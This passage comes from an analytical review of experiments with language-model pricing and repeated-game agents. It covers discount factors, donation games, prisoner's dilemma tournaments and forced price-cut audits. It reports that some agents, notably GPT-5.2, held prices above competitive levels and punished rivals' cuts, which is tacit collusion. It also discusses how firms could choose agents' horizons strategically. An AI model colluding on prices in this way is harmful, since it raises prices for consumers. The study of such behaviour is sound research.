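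Outside pricing, *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) did test a middle value. It uses a donation game, in which an agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that another agent gains. The study used discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 and ran each scenario five times. Most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, and the pattern was clearest for reasoning models. Language models can therefore respond to smaller differences in the discount factor than the one between zero and nearly one. However, cooperating in that game is a yes-or-no choice, while a pricing agent also has to find out which price is worth defending.

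### The same 0.95 in other markets

The other experiments by Keppo and colleagues keep the language models' prompted discount factor at 0.95 and vary other conditions. They show that the stated discount factor only loosely determines the price. The next table adds the competitive and joint-monopoly prices for each number of sellers, calculated from the demand formula.

| Patient sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Joint-monopoly price | Periods until prices came together |
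|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 195 |
| Three | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 208 |
| Four | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 542 |
| Five | 1.51 (lowest price in period 1,000) | 1.31 | 2.10 | Not within 1,000 |

Keppo and colleagues measure every price against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. By that measure, prices were 11 per cent above the competitive level with four sellers and only 3 per cent above it with five. Against the correct benchmark, the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, the figures are 23 per cent and about 15 per cent. So prices stayed well above the competitive level even in the most crowded market, although they fell sharply once there were more than three sellers.

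Impatience does not explain that fall. Under a grim trigger, the critical discount factor for the joint-monopoly price rises from 0.49 with three sellers to 0.62 with five, still far below 0.95. The agents' notes suggest that they found it harder to predict several rivals at once. With three sellers they wrote about matching each other at 2.00, and with five they wrote about the risk that someone would undercut them.

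Hiding one seller's prices from the other lowered the average price to 1.58, even though both sellers had a discount factor of 0.95. The seller without this data could not punish price cuts, so its rival had no reason to avoid them. In the run that the paper describes, the seller without the data chose 1.60 in the second period and stayed there, and its rival settled at 1.55, close to the most profitable single-period reply of 1.53.

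A language model paired with a Q-learning program never met the convergence condition. The lower of the two prices ended at 1.51 on average when the program had stopped learning and at 1.58 when it kept learning. Unequal model size had little effect on the price. A 32-billion-parameter agent and a 14-billion-parameter agent ended at 1.78, though they took more than twice as long to reach that price as two agents of equal size.

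### A patient seller beside a myopic one

The mixed DeepSeek pairs settled at a price of 1.62. Keppo and colleagues interpret this as tacit collusion weakened by a difference in patience. But their own theory predicts that one seller with a discount factor of 0 is enough to end collusion altogether and bring the price down to 1.47.

A price above 1.47 does not require collusion, however, if the patient seller understands how its rival behaves. A myopic seller charges whatever earns the most today, given the other price. When its rival becomes more expensive, it can raise its own price a little and still keep most of its customers. The patient seller can use this. If *R*(*p*₁) is the myopic seller's best reply to the price *p*₁, the patient seller looks for the price that solves

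$$\max_{p_1}\;(p_1-1)\,q_1\big(p_1,R(p_1)\big),\qquad\text{where}\qquad R(p_1)-1=\frac{0.25}{1-q_2}.$$

The first four rows below show what each seller would earn at different prices. The last row shows the prices where the mixed run that the paper describes in detail settled, and the profits those prices imply.

| | Patient seller's price | Myopic seller's price | Patient seller's profit | Myopic seller's profit |
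|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Best reply to 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.51 | 0.233 | 0.256 |
| Best reply to 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.55 | 0.237 | 0.295 |
| Best reply to 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.61 | 0.225 | 0.364 |
| Actual run | 1.65 | 1.60 | 0.264 | 0.298 |

The patient seller's most profitable price is about 1.64, at which it earns 6 per cent more than under competition. The myopic seller, which maximises only today's profit, charges a little less and earns 32 per cent more than under competition. The patient seller is a price leader, and the DeepSeek agent's price of 1.65 is almost exactly the leader's best price.

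Neither seller punishes the other in this arrangement. If the leader cut its price, the myopic seller would cut its own only because that would then maximize its profit, and Tran and Yu do not count such a response as punishment. With its rival at 1.60, the leader could raise its profit for one period to 0.279 by cutting its price to 1.53. It doesn't because its rival would then lower its price too, and only the leader needs the foresight to anticipate this.

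The real agents did not match the benchmark exactly. The best reply to 1.65 is 1.55, and the myopic agent charged five cents more. This cost it less than 1 per cent of its profit, so it could easily have missed the difference, or it may just have aimed to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Judging by the convergence rule, the other mixed runs were similar. The benchmark prices are about 6 per cent apart, too far for a run to count as settled, yet all ten runs settled. Across those runs, the myopic agents must have charged more on average than the price that would have maximised their single-period profit. Their higher prices helped the patient seller, whose profit of 0.264 is well above the 0.237 it could expect against a rival that always made its best reply.

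Price leadership involves patience, because the leader gives up profit now for a higher rival price next period. If the myopic seller responds one period late, the leader's best long-run price is 1.47 with a discount factor of 0, 1.54 with 0.5 and 1.63 with 0.95. This would be a good setting for testing whether a language model acts on a discount factor in its prompt. A researcher could pair the model with a program that always makes the best reply to the model's last price, and then vary the discount factor. The rival's behaviour would be known, and the price-leadership model predicts a particular price for each discount factor, whereas the theory of collusion gives only a maximum price.

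Leadership explains the patient pairs' prices less well. If two patient sellers each expected the other to follow a little over 40 per cent of any price change, both would charge roughly 1.66. Something more must have kept them at 1.80, either because they expected to be punished for cutting prices or because they did not try lower ones. Keppo and colleagues did not force any price cuts, so we cannot tell from their data which it was.

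### Why a number moved prices and a sentence did not

Perfectly rational firms could have produced both these results and those of Fish and colleagues, whose GPT-4 agents charged the same price whether or not their prompt stated a preference for earlier profit. The patient DeepSeek agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, also preferred earlier profit, and they charged 1.80. Both kinds of GPT-4 agent could be patient enough to collude, whereas the DeepSeek test compared agents on opposite sides of every critical discount factor.

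The form of the instruction may also have mattered. The number is precise and is listed with the seller's costs as a fact about the seller, while the sentence about earlier profit is vague. The choice of model may have mattered too. GPT-5-mini's response to the same two numbers was almost four times as large as DeepSeek's, so GPT-4 might have responded much less than either.

To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to vary the form and the strength of the discounting separately in one model. One pair of prompts would state discount factors of 0.95 and 0. Another pair would express the same preferences in words, for example that the owner can earn 5 per cent per period on money received now, or that the owner is closing the business after today and will get nothing from later sales. If strong discounting lowers prices in both forms and mild discounting in neither, the strength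 matters rather than the form. If only the numerical prompts lower prices, a principal who writes in ordinary language has much less control over the agent's patience than the DeepSeek results suggest.

The available evidence suggests that telling an agent later profit is worthless can lower its prices a great deal, but telling it that earlier profit is worth somewhat more probably won't.

### When it pays a firm to ask for patience

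A firm that writes its own prompt usually cannot see its rival's. The three DeepSeek pairings make it possible to check whether a firm would gain by switching prompts, which the GPT-4 pairs with mixed prompts did not settle. This table gives a firm's profit, again calculated from the prices, for each combination of its own instruction and its rival's. Only the average price is known for the mixed GPT-5-mini pairs, so for those the table gives the range that the 5 per cent rule allows.

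| Model and own instruction | Rival is patient | Rival is myopic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, patient | 0.327 | 0.264 |
| DeepSeek, myopic | 0.298 | 0.223 |
| GPT-5-mini, patient | 0.239 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| GPT-5-mini, myopic | 0.28 to 0.38 | 0.023 |

With DeepSeek, a firm earns more by giving its agent the patient instruction, whether its rival is patient or myopic. If the rival is patient, a firm that switches to a myopic agent undercuts it, but the rival then lowers its own price from 1.80 to 1.65, and the firm loses about 9 per cent of its profit. If the rival is myopic, a patient agent leads prices up and earns more than a second myopic agent would. This remains true even if the myopic rival makes its best reply every time, since a price leader can always charge the competitive price instead.

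However, the firm has to judge the instruction by its own profit. In the mixed pair, the myopic seller earns 0.298 and the patient one 0.264, so a manager whose bonus depends on beating the competitor would choose the myopic instruction and reduce both firms' profits.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that differences in firms' horizons could protect consumers, and ask whether those differences would last if firms chose their agents' goals strategically. The DeepSeek figures suggest they would not, because the firm with the myopic agent would earn more by making it patient, and the average price would then rise from 1.62 to 1.80. The firms would not need to make an agreement or know each other's prompts.

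GPT-5-mini gives firms different incentives. Against a myopic rival, a patient agent is worth more than ten times as much to a firm as a myopic one. Against a patient rival, the myopic agent does better, because two patient agents push the price so high that they lose most of their customers. Each firm would therefore want the horizon its rival did not choose. A firm that knew how its model behaved might avoid the problem by stating a price ceiling near 1.92, which would help it more than any change in the discount factor.

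## Stated horizons and default patience outside pricing

It is hard to infer an agent's patience from its prices. An agent can weigh the future exactly as its principal asked and still misjudge demand or stop experimenting too early, and its prices may then fit no discount factor, as GPT-5-mini's did. Simpler tasks avoid much of this problem. If a model only has to choose between two sums of money or decide whether to help a partner, and the prompt gives every payoff, its choices depend much more directly on how it weighs the future.

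### Patience when nobody specifies it

An instruction to be patient can do little to a model that is already patient, so its effect depends on the model's default patience. Fish and colleagues measured this default in 16 models with the Patience versus Impatience test, another part of EconEvals. In each question, the model chooses for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. Each model answers 4,800 questions, covering 240 combinations of sum and delay 20 times each. Half the repetitions reverse the order of the two options, in case a model favours whichever comes first.

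The score is the yearly interest rate that best fits a model's choices. A model that consistently applied a rate of 7 per cent would take the $100 over anything less than about $107 in a year, and wait for anything more. On a graph of how often it waits against the size of the later sum, its choices would form a step from 0 to 1 at about $107. Actual models are less consistent, so the researchers try every rate from 0 to 20 per cent in steps of 0.1 and keep the one whose step lies closest to the model's curve. Subtracting the remaining distance from 1 gives a reliability score.

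The rates ran from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini, the most patient model, to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was 11.3 per cent, and the other models' rates were 7.5 per cent or below. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.75) and tended to be higher in newer models. Most of these rates look like ordinary returns on savings or investments, so they may depend less on a preference for getting money early than on the models' estimates of what the user could earn on $100.

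Either way, the models are patient by the standards of the pricing experiments. An annual discount rate of 11.4 per cent corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.9. In the standard test market, two firms can sustain the joint-monopoly price if their discount factor between price changes is at least 0.39. Firms that discounted at 11.4 per cent a year would meet this condition even if they changed their prices only once every eight years. Differences in default patience are therefore far too small to explain why some models price higher than others. If anything, among the seven models that also took the collusiveness test, the less patient ones priced slightly higher.

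### Names and interest rates in the prompt

Fish and colleagues also checked whether small changes to the prompt affected the score. At a single delay, they gave six of the models 36 versions of the question, each with a different name for the user. The model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the scores and the name only 0.3 per cent, which is no more than chance would produce.

The test is narrow because all 36 versions make the same kind of change. None of them rephrases the question, moves the choice to a business setting, or describes the user as a long-term investor. The result shows that the scores are not just noise from irrelevant details, but it does not show how they would change if the prompt gave a different goal.

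Another part of the test adds a statement that the user wants choices consistent with a particular yearly interest rate. The researchers tried every whole rate from 1 to 20 per cent and, for each, the four later sums closest to the sum at which the two options are worth the same. At 10 per cent and a delay of one year, for example, that sum is $110.52, so the model had to turn down $109 and $110 but wait for $111 and $112. A model that ignored the instruction and kept to its own rate would get about half of these questions right. The 15 models tested got between 94 and 100 per cent right.

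So the same models can ignore a name and follow an interest rate, because the rate specifies how much the user values later money and a name doesn't. A human adviser should do the same. A model uses its default when the prompt leaves this open, so a stable default doesn't suggest that an explicit instruction will fail.

GPT-5 mini's score on the stated-rate questions rounds to 100 per cent. Yet with a discount factor of 0 in its pricing prompt, it passed up profits that any myopic firm would have taken. It probably understood the number itself. A short calculation is enough to answer the stated-rate questions, but an agent setting prices must also work out how its customers and its rival will respond.

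The EconEvals test could also show whether a goal of long-run profit makes a model more patient in general. A researcher would put the profit prompt, the undercutting prompt or a neutral prompt before the same 4,800 questions and compare the implied interest rates. Fish and colleagues did not run this comparison, so their results do not show whether a prompt that raises prices also changes a model's other choices between now and later.

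### Preferences, chances of continuing, and reminders

Studies of repeated games differ in how their prompts mention the future. A prompt can state a preference, such as a discount factor of 0.9, or the chance that play continues after each round, such as 90 per cent. It can also just remind the player to think ahead.

In theory, a stated discount factor and a stated chance of continuing are interchangeable. A discount factor of δ gives a payoff two rounds away a weight of δ². If the game instead continues after each round with probability *s*, the player has a chance of *s*² of collecting that payoff, which reduces its expected value in the same way. If both apply, the player uses their product, so a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90 per cent chance of continuing are equivalent to a discount factor of 0.855. This assumes that the player cares only about the expected total, not about risk.

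A reminder about later rounds is different because it changes neither the payoffs nor their weights. A rational player trying to maximise its total score already takes later rounds into account. If a reminder changes a model's behaviour, the model was making a mistake before the reminder or is making one after it.

### A discount factor in a donation game

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* tested stated preferences in a donation game. Nine copies of a model meet in pairs, and in each meeting a donor can give up 1 unit so that the recipient gains 5. No pair meets twice, so a recipient can never repay its donor directly. The recipient posts a public message about what the donor did, which later donors can read before deciding whether to help that donor. The prompt says that the game continues indefinitely, although the simulation stops after 36 rounds.

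An agent alternates between giving and receiving. If everyone refuses to help an agent that has ever refused, a donor that cooperates can expect −1 now, 5 in its next round, −1 in the one after, and so on. With discounting, this stream is worth

$$-1+5\delta-\delta^2+5\delta^3-\cdots=\frac{5\delta-1}{1-\delta^2},$$

and refusing is worth 0. Giving therefore pays when δ is at least 0.2. Of the three discount factors in the study, only 0.1 is below this threshold.

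The table shows how often donors gave. The last two columns also use a discount factor of 0.99, but in one the agents know that round 36 is the last, and in the other the recipients cannot post messages.

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 | 0.99, known last round | 0.99, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 80% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
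| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 27% | 90% | 94% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% | 96% | 36% |

OpenAI's o4-mini behaved almost exactly as theory suggests. It hardly ever gave when the discount factor was below the threshold and almost always gave when it was above. DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode behaved similarly. In one explanation at a discount factor of 0.5, it correctly put the value of cooperating at about 2, in line with the formula above. GPT-4o mini gave regardless of the discount factor. Llama 4 Maverick changed its behavior only between discount factors of 0.5 and 0.99, where the calculation gives no reason to change. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite varied so much between runs that its small changes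 across discount factors mean little.

The pricing experiments left open whether agents treat a high discount factor as a general signal to cooperate, and the last column helps answer this. In the donation game, six of the eight models gave nothing at a discount factor of 0.99 when there were no messages to reveal a refusal. A donor in that condition gains nothing by giving, however patient it is. These models were therefore responding to how their choice would affect them later, as well as to the discount factor.

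The prompt made this easier than it would be for a pricing agent. It listed every payoff and asked the donor whether deviating at this step would raise its total. An optional passage also recommended standard methods for solving repeated games, including working backwards from a known last round. Leaving this passage out made little difference to o4-mini or DeepSeek's reasoning mode at a discount factor of 0.99, but the researchers do not report this check for the lower discount factors.

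The prompt called every agent "far-sighted", even when the discount factor was 0.1. The models that stopped giving at 0.1 evidently followed the discount factor rather than the word "far-sighted". A pricing agent might do the same if its principal wrote both "long run" and a low discount factor into the prompt, although the donation prompt made the discount factor easier to follow by explaining "far-sighted" as maximising the discounted total.

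### A stated chance that the match will end

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a prisoner's dilemma would continue to another round. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Players are tempted to defect much as two firms charging high prices are tempted to undercut each other, except that each player has only two options.

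The players were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and ten simple programs, including tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Each tournament had 24 players and five phases, and the more successful players gained copies from one phase to the next. The prompt gave the language models the payoffs, the chance that the match would end after each round, the moves so far and the goal of maximising their total score.

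Under a grim trigger, the critical discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A 10 or 25 per cent chance of ending gives an effective discount factor of 0.9 or 0.75, well above the critical value, while a 75 per cent chance gives 0.25, well below it. The table shows how often each model cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Equivalent discount factor | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
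|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini cooperated a little less when the chance of a match ending rose to 25 per cent and almost never when it rose to 75 per cent, while GPT-4o mini kept cooperating. By the end of the tournament with the shortest matches, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places and GPT-4o mini held none. Two older models showed a similar contrast. Between the 10 and 25 per cent tournaments, cooperation fell from 63 to 47 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and stayed at about 80 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

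Payne and Alloui-Cros describe GPT-4o mini as doing the exact opposite of Gemini, because it cooperated more as the chance of a match ending rose. This is probably because the matches were shorter. GPT-4o mini usually opened by cooperating but seldom cooperated straight after an opponent had exploited it (about 16 per cent of the time in the tournament with a 10 per cent chance of ending). When the chance of ending is 75 per cent, around three quarters of all moves are opening moves, so the model had few occasions to retaliate. The figures are consistent with GPT-4o mini playing the same way whatever the chance of ending. Shorter matches cannot explain the fall in Gemini's cooperation, because its rate could not have been so low unless it defected on opening moves too.

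The models also explained each move. In a sample from the 75 per cent tournament, Gemini referred to the horizon in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations cites the 75 per cent chance but recommends cooperating because "this could foster trust and potentially lead to more cooperative rounds", which is not the conclusion a score-maximising player should draw from that number. Researchers who rely on a model's explanations to judge its patience could easily mistake such a sentence for evidence of careful planning.

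Each tournament ran only once, and the mix of opponents changed as successful players multiplied, so the small difference between Gemini's rates at 10 and 25 per cent could be due to chance. The drop at 75 per cent is much too large to explain that way.

### A reminder with the payoffs unchanged

In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had models play the same prisoner's dilemma for exactly 30 rounds against simple programs, with the stated goal of getting the highest total score. In one treatment, the prompt also included a reminder that the highest-scoring move in the current round will not always lead to the best total.

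The researchers added this sentence because Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, often assumed in its reasoning that its opponent would cooperate with some fixed probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 4*p* + 1, which is always more. The arithmetic is right for a single round, but it ignores how the current move affects the opponent's later moves. Qwen was already aiming for a high total score but was wrong about how to get one.

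Some of the opponents were generous and usually cooperated, while others were extortionate and cooperated just often enough to make giving in worthwhile. Jung and colleagues measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous opponents than with the extortionate ones. With the reminder, this difference rose from 53 to 80 percentage points for Qwen, mainly because it kept cooperating with generous opponents for longer. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B cooperated slightly more with the extortionate opponents, by 12 points without the reminder and 10 with it, so the reminder had little effect.

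Only these two models received the reminder, but Jung and colleagues write that it helped several reasoning models. One of their tables also compares Qwen's result with a baseline averaged over three models, which makes the improvement look like a rise from 29 to 80 points. Two models are too few to show that only reasoning models respond to reminders.

A larger difference in Qwen's cooperation between opponents also doesn't imply better planning. Against the most generous program, constant cooperation earns 3 points a round and constant defection about 2.2, so Qwen's extra cooperation raised its score. Cooperation also scores better against the most extortionate program, at about 1.9 points a round compared with 1 for constant defection, even though the program itself earns about 3.7. A player trying only to maximize its own total would cooperate with both nearly all the time, so the difference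 would be close to zero. With or without the reminder, Qwen soon stopped cooperating with extortionate opponents.

Qwen may have failed to detect that giving in was worthwhile, since these programs open with a defection and never cooperate right after their opponent defects. It may also have copied a human habit. In the experiment from which Jung and colleagues took the programs, people also adjusted to their opponents, sustaining cooperation with generous ones but not with extortionate ones. The reminder corrected one short-sighted calculation but did not make Qwen maximise its long-run payoff.

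### Which statements moved the models

Stated discount factors and stated chances of continuing both had large effects, but only on some models. In the donation game, raising the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.99 increased giving by at least 65 percentage points in five of the eight models. Varying the chance of ending completely changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's play but hardly affected GPT-4o mini's. A known last round, which means the chance of continuing drops to zero at a set time, had the broadest effect, greatly reducing giving in seven of eight models. The evidence on reminders comes from only two models, one of which responded.

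None of these studies shows whether a model responds the same way to a preference, stated as a discount factor, and to an equivalent chance that the game continues. Testing this would require one model to play the same game with a discount factor of 0.25 and, separately, with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round. GPT-4o mini is the only model that both kinds of study tested, and neither kind of statement seems to have affected its play.

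Human players tend to respond less sharply than the most responsive models. In Dal Bó's experiment, crossing the critical value raised cooperation by less than 20 percentage points, while o4-mini's cooperation rate rose from 1 to 97 per cent. The comparison is rough, because o4-mini's discount factor changed much more and the games were different. The contrast is clearer in games with a known end. Jung and colleagues note from earlier experiments that people tend to cooperate at first and stop as the end approaches, but six of the eight models in the donation game gave almost nothing from the start. Findings about how people respond to horizons therefore don't reliably predict what a pricing agent will do with the same information.

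The phrase "in the long run" in a pricing prompt is closest to a reminder, since it gives neither a discount factor nor a probability that the market will close. Models that discount at 4 to 11 per cent a year without being prompted to be patient can hardly become more patient. If the phrase does raise prices, it probably does so either by stopping an agent from treating each period as the only one, as the reminder did with Qwen, or by suggesting a style of pricing.

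## Forcing a price cut to see whether the rival punishes it

Tran and Yu argue that high prices amount to collusion only if rivals would punish a firm for undercutting. In their audit, they force price cuts in simulated markets to look for that punishment. They also compare a long-run goal with a goal that covers only the current period, a comparison missing from the GPT-4 experiments.

### Two copies of one market

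For the forced-deviation test, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including both agents' histories and notes and the settings that determine the randomness in each model's later answers. They replace one firm's price in one copy for a single period, then run both copies for several more periods.

Suppose both firms charge 1.81 and, in one of the two copies, the researchers force one firm down to 1.63, a cut of 10 per cent. If the rival charges 1.63 in the next period of that copy and 1.81 in the other, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. If it charges 1.72 instead of 1.63, its response is 0.5.

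A rival's response counts as punishment only if it is clearly above the best-response baseline, which is the share of the cut that a myopic firm would follow. Tran and Yu calculate this baseline for each session, and at 1.81 it is about 0.43.

The table shows why the size of the response matters. It assumes the firm that cut its price returns to 1.81 in the next period, and its rival returns to it one period after that. Profits are per potential customer, and the net gain uses a discount factor of 0.95.

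| Rival's price after the cut | Profit when cutting | Profit in the next period | Net gain, as a share of one period's competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 (no response) | 0.367 | 0.328 | +18% |
| 1.73 (best response) | 0.367 | 0.286 | 0% |
| 1.63 (full match) | 0.367 | 0.230 | −24% |

Without the cut, the firm would have earned 0.328 in both periods. If the rival fully matches the cut for one period, that is enough to deter a firm whose discount factor is above about 0.40. But a rival that only maximises its current profit also removes the whole gain, so an unprofitable cut is weak evidence of punishment. For prompted agents, Tran and Yu rely mainly on the size of the rival's response.

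The two copies are not always identical before the cut takes effect. When Tran and Yu ran the test without a cut, a model run on their own machines gave the same answer in both copies 94 to 98 per cent of the time, while an OpenAI model did so 23 to 45 per cent of the time. These mismatches make individual results noisier but do not bias them.

### Checks on the test

Tran and Yu also tested agents that have no reason to collude, such as those whose goal is limited to current profit. If these myopic agents respond to a cut as strongly as agents with a long-run goal, the response is probably not punishment. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, followed one kind of cut by 0.51, slightly more than its baseline. With a myopic goal it still followed by 0.48, so Tran and Yu did not count it as a punisher.

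A second check changes the currency unit. Multiplying costs and customers' valuations by ten also multiplies the competitive and joint-monopoly prices by ten, so an agent that understands its market should multiply its own price by ten. An agent whose price moves closer to one of those benchmarks, relative to the new scale, is probably reacting to the size of the numbers in its prompt.

To check that the test could detect punishment, the researchers also told agents running on Qwen3-8B to hold the joint-monopoly price and respond to a price cut by charging the competitive price for one period. These agents responded by 1.72, and the firm that cut its price lost more than two periods' worth of competitive profit by doing so. Q-learning programs like those of Calvano and colleagues responded by 1.30.

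However, a rival's response can look like a deterrent without being one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and then switched learning off. A one-period undercut lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the most profitable long-term plan against the same rival, which could include repeated cuts, raised a firm's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average. Rivals also lowered their prices after a forced price increase, as Tran and Yu had found. A response to a one-period cut is therefore good evidence that an agent reacts strongly, but it doesn't prove that the reaction keeps prices high.

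### Nine models with a prompt and no extra training

Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the standard test market. Six received a short prompt with the goal of maximising total profit over all periods. The other three received the profit prompt and the two files of notes from the GPT-4 experiments. In the table, a price index of 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the joint-monopoly price. The responses shown are to a 10 per cent price cut, except for Qwen3-8B, where the price was cut to the most profitable level for a single period. The last column shows how often agents with the long-run goal mentioned a price war or retaliation.

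| Model | Price index, long-run goal | Same goal, currency × 10 | Price index, current-period goal | Response to a cut | Answers mentioning price wars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.02 | 1.87 | 2.16 | 0.14 | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.86 | 0.98 | 2.16 | 0.09 | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 9% |
| Phi-4 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0% |
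| OLMo-2-13B | 0.26 | −0.19 | −0.54 | 0.02 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.15 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.42 | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.23 | Not tested | 0.01 | 1.01 | 46% |

Only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. Several other models priced high for reasons that had little to do with their rival. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, charged close to the joint-monopoly price when its cost was 1 (about 1.86), but slightly below the competitive price when its cost was 10 (about 14.30). The incentives were identical in both cases, so its high price in the first cannot be evidence of a strategy.

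The agents' answers were again a poor guide to their behaviour. Price wars or retaliation came up in 9 per cent of Mistral-7B's answers, and in 15 per cent of Qwen3-8B's when Tran and Yu let it reason before answering. After a rival cut its price, neither model cut its own by more than a firm interested only in current profit would have.

One punisher out of nine is weak evidence about how common punishment is among capable agents. Two of the Qwen models priced so high that they earned less than the competitive profit. Qwen3-32B failed a simpler test, earning only 68 per cent of the available profit against a rival with a fixed price. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b passed that test but charged close to the competitive price, so it had little extra profit to protect. GPT-5.2 was the only model that followed cuts closely and also reached high, profitable prices in some sessions. Tran and Yu tested newer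 OpenAI models only in a simulated financial market, where no model punished unless told to.

### GPT-5.2 and the sentence that stopped it punishing

Fish and colleagues had already found high average prices with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 periods with the same prompt and high reasoning effort, and forced three 10 per cent price cuts in each session. On average the rival matched the cut almost exactly (a response of 1.01, against a baseline of 0.37). Its price stayed lower for several periods, by 0.49 to 0.83 of the cut.

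The three cuts in a session are not independent tests, so a cautious calculation counts each session as a single observation. On that basis, the response was probably still at least 0.77, about twice the baseline. The average response to larger cuts was similar, but it varied so much that the same calculation cannot rule out an ordinary best response.

Strong responses did not usually produce a cartel. Two sessions settled at stable, profitable prices, 1.81 and 1.87, where the firms earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. A third session settled at 2.56, where they earned 61 per cent of the competitive profit. Two sessions ended with low prices, in one the firms charged very different prices, and in the other two prices were still falling. Average profit over the second half of the sessions was 14 per cent above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

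The agents seem to have defended whatever price they reached, even a bad one. Nine of their 16 final plans included a rule to match a lower rival price. In the session at 2.56, where both firms would have gained from charging less, an agent planned to match any price below 2.55 and return to 2.56 once its rival's price had recovered.

The average response might have come mainly from sessions that looked nothing like a cartel, so Tran and Yu rebuilt the sessions at 1.81 and 1.87 from the saved prices and notes and forced six more cuts in each. The responses were 0.99 and 1.01. In the first session, both firms were back at 1.81 one period after five of the six cuts. In the second, part of the reduction lasted for six periods. Because Tran and Yu chose these sessions for their prices, the re-test shows how GPT-5.2 behaves once it has reached a cartel-like price but doesn't measure how often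 it reaches one.

They then rebuilt the 1.81 session again and changed only the sentence stating the goal. The new goal was profit in the current period, with the added statement that "profit in future periods does not count". The agent had the same price history and notes, including the rule to match cuts. After four forced cuts, its average response was 0.40, close to the 0.43 expected from a firm that maximises current profit. An agent that only copied its rival's price or followed its notes would have matched the cuts under either goal. Four cuts in one session are a small sample, but the result is direct evidence that GPT-5.2 punishes because of its stated horizon.

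The effect on prices was also large. Tran and Yu ran six full sessions in which GPT-5.2 had the current-period goal from the start, and the average price was 1.48, almost exactly the competitive level. With the long-run goal, even the lowest-priced session averaged about 1.56 in its second half. A principal can therefore change this model's prices with an ordinary sentence, without giving a numerical discount factor. The sentence about earlier profit had no visible effect on GPT-4, but it implied much milder discounting.

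GPT-5.2's notes also changed, with mentions of price wars or retaliation falling from 46 per cent of answers to 2 per cent. Fish and colleagues had suggested that telling GPT-4 to care less about the future might make it think about the future more, but the opposite happened here with a stronger instruction and a newer model.

Most of the other models in the table responded little to the change of horizon. OLMo-2-13B charged much less, but its price fell far below the competitive level and it earned only a quarter of the competitive profit, which impatience cannot explain. Tran and Yu did not test any goal between the two extremes. Their experiment shows that GPT-5.2 responds differently to a goal that counts later profit than to one that ignores it, but not that it weighs later profit in proportion to a discount factor.

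It is less clear whether GPT-5.2 agents kept their prices high because they expected punishment for cutting them. At 1.81, an agent could have raised its profit for one period by about 12 per cent by charging 1.61. It may have stayed at 1.81 because it expected its rival to match the cut, or because it had stopped looking for a better price. Telling an agent that its rival's price is fixed would help to distinguish the two explanations, since a patient agent would then gain by undercutting.

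### What the baseline means for the earlier regressions

Fish and colleagues interpreted the positive link between a GPT-4 agent's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of reward and punishment. But their coefficients, 0.103 with the profit prompt and 0.022 with the undercutting prompt, are well below the best-response baseline of 0.29 to 0.44. Taken at face value, these coefficients mean that the GPT-4 agents followed their rivals' prices less closely than a myopic firm would.

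Tran and Yu found a coefficient of 0.11 for gpt-oss-20b at high reasoning effort, almost the same as GPT-4's with the profit prompt. Yet when they forced a 10 per cent price cut, the rival's response was only 0.05.

GPT-4 could still have punished some price cuts despite the low coefficients, because the regression averages over ordinary price movements, many of them small and some upward. An agent that ignored changes of a cent or two but matched every 10 per cent cut could have a low coefficient. The baseline also assumes that a firm knows its demand and correctly predicts its rival's next price, whereas the GPT-4 agents had to estimate both from their records.

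The timing of the response matters too. The regression includes the agent's own previous price, so part of its response appears only in later periods. If a rival cuts its price and keeps it low, the total response implied by the equation is

$$\frac{c}{1-b},$$

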